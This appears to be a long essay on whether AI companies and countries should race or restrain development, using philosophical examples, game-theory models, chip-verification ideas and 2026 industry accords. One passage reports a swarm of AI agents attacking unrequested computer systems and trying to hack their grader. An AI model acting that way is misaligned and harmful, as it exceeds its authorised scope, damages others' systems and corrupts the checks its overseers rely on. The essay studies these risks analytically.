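In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams described George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would probably push the work faster. The older chemist admits that he wants George hired partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

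George's friend is making the stronger claim. Williams thought that under utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on welfare, George should obviously accept. He objected that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. In another of his examples, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but will free nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses and the captain tells him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying, because Jim hasn't made the soldiers shoot. Similarly, if a careful AI company stops and a reckless one goes on to build superintelligence, the reckless company is still responsible for building it.

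Glover replied that people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean often leave others to suffer the consequences. He named their rule after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a brave man lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought we could admire someone who cannot bring himself to shoot a captive, and still think he chose wrongly. If a company really could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point by building AI, it would be terrible to refuse just to stay innocent, because that would mean 80 million more expected deaths.

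Williams stipulated that the other chemist would do more damage than George, but the founders of an AI company can't just assume that their rivals would do more damage than they would. George would fill an existing post and do less in it than the other chemist, whereas founders create a new laboratory, raise billions of dollars and give every rival a reason to hurry.

### Eighty million deaths, for or against

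Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% with a certain company in the race. If it would have been 19% without the company, then the company's presence causes 80 million deaths in expectation. If it would have been 21%, the company's presence saves 80 million lives in expectation. These figures are averages over possible futures, since the danger is that everyone dies. People disagree about whether the company raises or lowers the risk, which depends on what would have happened without it.

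Being more careful than its rivals does not guarantee that a company lowers the overall risk by taking part. In the invented figures below, the company has a one-in-four chance of building superintelligence first. The risk is 14% if it does and 22% if a rival does, so the overall risk is 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 22% = 20%.

| | Company lowers the risk | Company raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the company builds it first | 14% | 14% |
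| Risk if a rival builds it first | 22% | 22% |
| Overall risk with the company | 20% | 20% |
| Overall risk if the company did not exist | 21% | 19% |
| Expected deaths the company causes or prevents | Prevents 80 million | Causes 80 million |

The columns differ only in how much the company makes its rivals hurry. In the left-hand column, its competition raises the danger of a rival's AI by one percentage point, from 21% to 22%. In the right-hand column, it raises the danger by three points, which cancels the whole benefit of the company's greater care. To know whether a careful company does good, we would therefore have to predict how fast and how carelessly its rivals would have worked without it, and no one can do that well enough to estimate the danger to within a point or two.

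### Why every company can think it is the careful one

The company that makes this estimate is judging itself. Its staff see their own safety work every day, but learn about a rival's mainly when something goes wrong. People who find the company reckless tend to leave or never join. The people making the estimate also have money at stake. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that Amodei's November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

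Even honest estimates would be misleading, because people who expect to do harm don't start companies. Suppose ten equally able groups consider starting one, and each would actually raise the risk by a point. Their estimates vary widely. Eight groups conclude that they would make things worse and stay out, while the other two conclude that they would help and go ahead. The founders of every existing company would then sincerely but wrongly believe they were reducing the danger.

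The companies can't all be more careful than one another, but they could conceivably all be right that they lower the risk, given that the others exist. Suppose the risk is 20% with three companies and would be 24% with any two of them, perhaps because each checks the others' work. Each company then lowers the risk by four percentage points, given the other two. But if nobody else would build superintelligence, the three have together raised the risk from zero to 20%. In that case, they should all stop, even though each is right that it lowers the risk given the others.

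Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, complains that every side can reason that it is the good side and should therefore build AI first. His test is whether the world would be better if everyone treated others this way. Glover was wary of such tests because the answer depends on how one describes the act. "Everyone builds dangerous AI" is a terrible rule, but "build it only if your replacement would be worse" sounds sensible, and if everyone applied it correctly, only the most careful would build. Buterin's complaint still holds, because people do not apply the rule correctly. They each wrongly believe that their replacement would be worse, so they all conclude that they should build.

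Outside inspectors could correct some of this. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They can find out how well it tests its models, which makes its claim to be careful easier to check, but they can't observe how its rivals would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

### Amodei's case for building

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build it and isn't fixed. He thinks this matters enormously when many groups can build it. His argument for Anthropic is a version of the stronger claim. He thinks that by working carefully, Anthropic can make the whole industry less risky than it would be if the company didn't exist.

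Amodei calls the method a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy, and tries to show that responsible practices attract staff and customers. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to finish safe AI before others can finish unsafe AI.

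This could reverse the result in the invented example. If pressure from the careful company cut the danger of a rival's AI from 22% to 20%, the overall risk would be 18.5%. The company would then save lives even if the risk without it were only 19%. Most of the evidence that this happens comes from Amodei's own experience of hiring. But CA23 (2026), who calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Amodei concedes that a race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

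He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop".

That promise covers less than it seems to. If safe superintelligence would take twenty years of work but companies were on course to build superintelligence in three, Anthropic could still believe that safe AI is possible. The promise would then give it no reason to stop, although the danger would be extreme. Amodei's answer is to slow down. He wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous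 ones, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

It is also odd for him to use the word "infeasible" as a bystander might, because he runs one of the few companies that would have to agree to a pause. Nate Soares writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is not sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

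### What companies have given up on their own

Companies sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

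As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement, and he describes the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, over safety concerns. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The interruption lasted only weeks. By 19 November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

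The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait. He supposed that, once runaway self-improvement began, AI would need six more generations to reach a point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that all progress would halt during each wait. The six waits would then give humanity 84 extra days of life. Both assumptions are generous to Anthropic, and Häggström suspects that six generations is far too many.

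Amodei wants the law to make every company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström calculates that six such waits would add up to 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei says would help. But Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will too. Häggström finds this indefensible. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so.

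A company that follows this principle can delay its own work without delaying the disaster. If its rivals are a month behind, halting alone may postpone superintelligence by about a month and then leave less careful people in the lead. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). His first choice is for everyone to pause together, but he compares halting alone to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

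Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes those comparisons and offers others. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. His comparison is better than Alexander's in one way, because Ukraine's army would not endanger humanity by winning. But it assumes a government strong enough to arrest both groups, and no government has that power over every AI developer.

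### Spending a lead and leaving the race

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, uses the term "capability restraint" for slowing, pausing or limiting gains in AI ability so that safety work can keep up. He describes two ways a company can do this alone. It can "burn a lead", which means getting ahead and then using the extra time for safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it.

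A company that uses its lead to slow down can do so only until its rivals catch up. If several careful companies race to build leads they can use this way, none of them may end up with much of one. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. In mid-November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one measure of capability and was three points behind on another. On these figures, no company could get the extra year or two that Amodei wants from its own lead.

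A company can drop out of the race even without a lead. Carlsmith lists several motives for doing so, most of which would be familiar to Glover. The company may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another will. It may hope to reduce the pressure on others to race, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. It could also keep doing safety research and give the results away. But the companies that stay in the race would remain dangerous, and the research would help only if they used it.

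In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that dropping out would be actively harmful, because safety takes money and time that only companies with a comfortable lead can spare. If the leaders paused, he says, the others would catch up, and all of them would take bigger risks. The automation company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. His argument is plausible for a long halt, but a leader could take a short one and still be ahead.

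Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures where people survive, the more careful companies reached powerful AI first. He still thinks people should stop building something that might kill everyone unless they have a very good reason to go on. He also thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm clearly do some good, which is the effect Glover hoped a principled refusal would have.

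A company could pause temporarily instead of racing or leaving for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one of the leading companies stop its capability research, say so publicly, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would invite others to do the same, and resume training if they didn't. The company would risk some weeks or months of its lead, but it would find out whether its rivals were willing to stop, which it can now only guess. Irving acknowledges that the evidence for deciding whether to resume would be ambiguous. A rival might announce a pause and carry on quietly, or slow down for its own reasons, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

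## How rivals could stop together

A pause like Irving's would give a company some idea of whether its rivals were willing to stop. But even rivals who all wanted to stop might carry on, because each would have to trust the others to keep their word for years, while any of them could gain a fortune or a military advantage by cheating.

### Two countries and three games

Carlsmith imagines two countries, A and B, that could each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. A thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if only A rushes and 60% if only B does, because it trusts B's engineers less than its own. If neither rushes, both have time for safety work, and the eventual risk is 10%.

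A's best choice also depends on how much it would like the world that follows if people survive. Carlsmith puts no numbers on that, so the ones here are purely illustrative. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to A, a world led by A is worth 1, and a world led by B is worth 0.2. If neither country rushes, the result is a mixed order that neither dominates, worth some amount *m*. A can then multiply the chance of survival by the value of the world that survives:

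- If A rushes alone, it gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- If only B rushes, A gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.
- If both rush and each is equally likely to win, A gets the average of those two results, 0.29.
- If neither rushes, A gets 0.9 × *m*.

When B rushes, A should rush too, since 0.29 is better than 0.08. When B holds back, A should hold back only if 0.9*m* is more than 0.5. If B sees the situation in the same way with the roles reversed, the value of *m* decides which game they are playing:

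| Value of the mixed order | A's best choice if B holds back | Does A prefer joint restraint to a race? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.56 | Hold back | Yes | Stag hunt |
| Between about 0.32 and 0.56 | Rush | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Below about 0.32 | Rush | No | Neither country wants an agreement |

In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, and by defecting if the other defects. The name comes from hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

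Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would rush even if it knew B would hold back, so a promise would do little without enforcement. In a stag hunt, A would not want to rush if it trusted B to hold back, because rushing alone would raise its own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points.

Trust may still be hard to establish. If the mixed order is worth 0.6, halfway between A's rule and B's, joint restraint is worth 0.54 to A, only 0.04 more than the 0.5 it gets from rushing alone. A loses 0.21 if it holds back while B rushes, so it should hold back only if it is at least 84% sure that B will too. If the two countries had agreed to share power in a way that made the mixed order worth 0.8, A would need to be only about 49% sure. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. When A's politicians say that B is bound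 to cheat, B's leaders have good reason to expect A to rush, and should then rush themselves.

The game also depends on how much safer a delay makes AI. If the risk after joint restraint were 20% instead of 10%, restraint would be worth 0.48 to A at *m* = 0.6, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals therefore have more reason to wait when safety researchers can show that they would use the time well. Racing might also make both countries so careless that each would do best to hold back whatever the other did. With these values, that would happen if the risk of extinction in a race rose above about 87%.

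### A rival who doubts the danger

So far both countries have taken the risk equally seriously. Suppose now that B thinks every one of these dangers is half as large as A does, or doesn't believe in them at all. With the mixed order worth 0.6, B would value the four outcomes like this:

| B's view of the risk | B rushes alone | Neither rushes | Both rush | Only A rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as A's | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
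| Half as large | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| No risk | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A half-sceptical B is in a prisoner's dilemma. It would welcome an agreement that held, but would break it if it could. If B sees no risk, joint restraint is no better for it than a race. Carlsmith points out that such a rival fits neither game, since it would rush whatever the others did and might not even want a treaty that worked. If A cares only about these payoffs, it then has to rush too, even though it fears the result.

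In a comment under Sharpe's essay, Barnett attributed the race to different estimates of the risk rather than to a trap. Both explanations are right in this example, because B rushes on the basis of its own estimate and A rushes because B does.

Sceptics may have other reasons to sign. Carlsmith suggests that a government not convinced that humans could lose control of AI might still fear that a rival would use it to gain military supremacy, or that terrorists would use it to make a biological weapon. In the model, a complete sceptic prefers joint restraint to a race if the mixed order is worth more than 0.6, though it would still cheat if it thought nobody would notice.

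### One reckless developer out of ten

With more than two rivals, an agreement can fail because of a single mistake. Suppose ten well-meaning developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to go ahead. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead.

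When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, and that member is more likely than the rest to have made an error. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The founders of AI companies may be selected for optimism in the same way. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that someone who can act alone should give weight to the judgement of those who decided not to act.

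The chance that at least one developer goes ahead rises from about 10% with two developers to 64% with twenty. To keep it below 10% with ten developers, each would have to be about 99% reliable. These figures are for a single decision, and developers would face similar decisions with every new generation of chips.

Real developers share research and staff, so their decisions are not independent. They may all be right or all be wrong, so the chance that at least one goes ahead could be well below 40%. But one developer's choice changes everyone else's. In the two-country model, A stops holding back as soon as it learns that B is rushing, so a single error could restart the race.

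### Chips and inspectors

An agreement can survive some temptation to cheat if each side would probably notice cheating in time to respond. Suppose the mixed order is worth 0.5 to A, which puts A in a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.45 to A, and rushing in secret is worth 0.5. But if B finds out early enough to join the race, A gets only 0.29. A therefore does better to keep the agreement if the chance of discovery is above 24%. For a half-sceptical rival that values the mixed order at 0.6, the chance of discovery would have to be about 60%. Inspection could not deter a rival that sees no risk and no benefit in restraint.

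Inspectors have the best chance of noticing cheating if they watch the hardware. Carlsmith points out that the supply of advanced chips depends heavily on a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips. Their equipment is extremely expensive and hard to copy. The data centres that use the chips need a lot of power and construction, although developers can spread computing across several sites.

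Carlsmith refers to several chip features, discussed by Aguirre, that could help. A chip could report its location. It could connect only to approved chips, which would stop anyone from secretly joining thousands of them together. It could also limit how much work it does before its owner needs new permission, or keep a record that proves what kind of training it has done. Inspectors could compare these records with the number of chips each factory made and each data centre bought.

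None of this stops a government from expelling the inspectors and starting again. Carlsmith thinks an agreement might need the threat of a cyberattack or a military strike in reserve. Countries could agree to build their data centres in places where the others could easily destroy them. That would make each country's promise more believable, because a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its own data centres. But it would also give a nervous government a target in a crisis, and a war between great powers could itself be a catastrophe.

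A country can also make its intentions believable by giving up something valuable in advance. Dismantling a chip factory is more convincing than a speech, because a government that planned to cheat would want to keep the factory. Krueger's plan to get rid of advanced chips would have this advantage, but persuading a government to agree to it before it trusted the others would be very hard.

Carlsmith describes two opposite ways of getting countries to cooperate. In 2024 Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies that would block its adversaries' access to chips, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that accepted its strategy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, begins with the United States and China as willing partners. They would limit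 the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how they were used. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Amodei's coalition would have to win a dangerous race before it could restrain anyone. The treaty avoids the race, but it depends on two governments that distrust each other. Countries could also hold one another back without any agreement, by sabotaging each other's most advanced projects. Carlsmith thinks this could play some role, but finds it dangerously unstable because it would fail as soon as one country learned to defend itself.

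### When less hardware is enough

Limits on chips work less well as developers learn to do more with each chip. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If the leading developers stop completely, someone with a fraction of their computing power can catch up just by improving the software. This takes a little over three halvings with a tenth of the computing power, and between six and seven with a hundredth.

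| Cheat's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| One hundredth | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

These figures assume that software keeps improving at the same rate during a pause. Carlsmith, like Heninger, expects improvement to slow down if fewer people work on it and they have less computing power for experiments. Automated research could speed it up. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. In that case, software could improve faster than even the five-month column assumes.

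Algorithms are also much harder for inspectors to monitor than factories. The United States might confirm that China had built no new data centres but not know whether a small team was secretly improving its training methods on chips the inspectors had missed. To be confident that nobody anywhere was doing such work, governments would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than controls on chips. Without one, each country may assume that the others are continuing their research and continue its own. The race would then carry on in software, and each side would know that the treaty could last only until that race produced something dangerous.

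Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, especially if it kept lowering the permitted amount of computation. He thinks difficulties with algorithms could cause a pause of several decades to fail.

Governments may not have this option for long. *The Closing Window* (2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how they could become unable to restrain AI even if they later decided to. The likely causes include the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Once chips are in thousands of unknown places, they will be hard to find under a new treaty. Even people who don't yet want to stop AI development therefore have a reason to start counting chips now, which Carlsmith calls "building the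 brakes".

### Who gives permission to go on

A temporary halt also needs a way to end. Carlsmith prefers a series of limits to one long pause, with developers having to show that each stage is safe before they begin it. Within one country, this is fairly easy to imagine. A company would submit its evidence to a regulator, which would keep the company's secrets and give or refuse permission, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any.

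An international regulator could leak one rival's methods to another. If American developers needed its permission, they might have to show its staff how they train their models. The US government would assume that some of those staff worked for China, and that China would use what they learned in any secret project of its own. Chinese officials would suspect the Americans of the same. If the regulator demanded more evidence, each application would become more useful to anyone who wanted to cheat.

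Something similar already happens inside the United States. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR could reveal that material had been deleted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know whether they have to take those findings on trust. A rival government would probably want more than that before agreeing to hold back.

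Carlsmith suggests that AI might help check safety evidence without exposing secrets, or that countries might find evaluators whom everyone considers neutral. Countries could also share all their methods, but then the leader would have to give up its lead. A treaty that stopped development, with no procedure for resuming it, would avoid the risk of exposing secrets. But he thinks fewer governments would sign it and that it would leave too little room for the safety research that is the point of waiting.

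### What binds in the agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei published a plan for what he calls "pacing the frontier". He was partly reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of more capable agents might take over the entire internet.

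Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In the November sequel, Amodei outlined laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development.

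So far, only Anthropic has committed to the first step of this plan, and it did so voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures for how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it divides its computing power. If every developer published these figures, a sudden increase in automated research would be much harder to hide. But Anthropic still chooses what to publish, and it could stop if its rivals did not do the same.

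Companies also face a legal obstacle to the second step. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

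The suit is a problem for anyone who hopes that companies will stop by exchanging conditional promises. A company may need to tell a rival "We will stop if you do," but a plaintiff could quote that in court. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety research or agree on tests. A limit on how fast they improve their products would be legally safer if a law imposed it, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

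On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

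The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its four layers limits how capable a model may become. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. The accord leaves open turning its measures into law. Outside auditors would be useful to any later agreement that did set limits, but the accord alone doesn't change what a company would gain by rushing.

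The only step involving China, and the most modest, is a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House moved to set it up in September, and Amodei welcomed this. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, and officials who deal with each other in emergencies may come to trust each other more. But it doesn't require either country to slow down. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. That may preserve an American lead, but Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they are being asked to stay behind.

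OpenAI came closest to proposing a common limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that they think every leading developer should make the same commitment. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says its own temporary halt in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

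Constantin notes that the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a short comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did propose a way of measuring progress, which is necessary for enforcing any limit.

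The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of *N* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the pretraining loss, which carries the same information.

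Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures and suggested that developers adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR that gives a good reason to prefer limits on perplexity to counting chips. Much of the progress now comes from using computation more efficiently, and a better algorithm lowers perplexity even if the developer buys no new hardware. Unlike a cap on computation, a limit on perplexity would therefore not need constant tightening.

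Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures, and gave three drawbacks of relying on pretraining loss. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples from OpenAI's models:

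| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower, so better, for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as strong. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time they gained from a pretraining limit to find better ways to train.

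Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would make the limit harder to dodge, but companies would also have to agree on the tests, how to weigh them, and what to do when only one score exceeded its limit. Still, by early December the two companies had shared information with each other that competitors usually keep secret. They were disagreeing about where to measure rather than whether to, though neither had agreed to stop at any particular point.

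### What stopping together could cost

Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint, but he thinks its advocates should be more open about the harm it could do. Apart from the deaths that slower medical progress might cause, he worries most about concentrated power. Within a country, a regulator can tell companies to stop or go without controlling any AI itself. Internationally, no neutral body has that authority, so governments might give it to a single joint project, or a dominant country might enforce the rules with its own AI and weapons. Whoever ran such a system could use it to entrench their own power. In OpenAI's post, Altman and Brockman say one benefit of competition is that it prevents concentrated power, and a worldwide limit could reduce that competition.

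An unrestrained race can also concentrate power, since it might leave one company or government with superintelligence and no rivals able to resist it. Carlsmith notes that a delay could give societies time to build better safeguards, and that a treaty could divide oversight among several bodies, require them to publish their decisions, and expire unless governments renewed it. Expiry dates would reassure people who fear a permanent world authority, but they would also give every member a regular chance to leave.

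He also worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states if only democracies regulated their companies, or if a pause gave China time to catch up. In the two-country model, suppose A is ahead and would win a race four times out of five. Racing is then worth about 0.42 to A, while joint restraint is worth 0.54 if the mixed order is still worth 0.6. But if B used the pause to catch up and claim a larger share of power, and this reduced the mixed order's worth to A to 0.45, restraint would be worth about 0.41 and A would rather race.

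Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety have been too ready to dismiss this trade-off. Some people assume that permanent dictatorship could never be nearly as bad as extinction, and others that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, so it doesn't matter who builds it. He doubts that either assumption is safe enough to rely on. A treaty that froze both sides in place would protect A's lead but give B less reason to sign. The terms would have to leave each country better off than it would expect to be in a race, and the two may disagree about who would win.

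A halt might also lead to a sudden jump in capability once it ended. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so when it ended, developers could immediately train much larger models than before. Capability might then rise very quickly until it reached the level it would have had without the ban, and safety researchers would have to deal with several years of progress in perhaps a few months. The article looks for similar jumps in the history of other technologies and finds none.

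AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training computation would lead to unusually rapid progress later only if the restriction either ended suddenly or was evaded, and developers could make up most of the ground they had lost. Governments can guard against a sudden end by raising the limit in small steps, so that nobody can go straight from an old model to a giant one. They have less control over whether a treaty collapses because a member has cheated, and such a collapse would bring the sudden jump when the rivals trusted each other least.

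## Whether human labour must lose its value

A treaty that kept people in control of AI would not by itself protect their jobs. The other outcome that premise 1 warns of, full automation, could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

### Two dollars an hour

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour processing insurance claims, and a machine can do an hour of equally good work for $2. No employer then needs to pay the clerk more than $2 an hour. She could train for another job, as many workers did after earlier inventions, but if machines can do that job just as cheaply, employers won't need to pay her more than $2 an hour there either. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that if machines can do more and more tasks cheaply, their cost will determine wages, which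 could eventually fall below what a person needs to live.

The ceiling applies only where buyers consider the work equal. Computers have played better chess than the world champion for decades, but people still follow human tournaments. Some patients will want a human nurse, whatever a robot can do. These jobs may last, but there would have to be enough of them to employ a whole workforce, and the customers would need a source of income.

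Economists also have an older reply, the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which people are like ants beside a far superior AI. The AI might still trade with the ants, because doing their work itself would take time away from something better.

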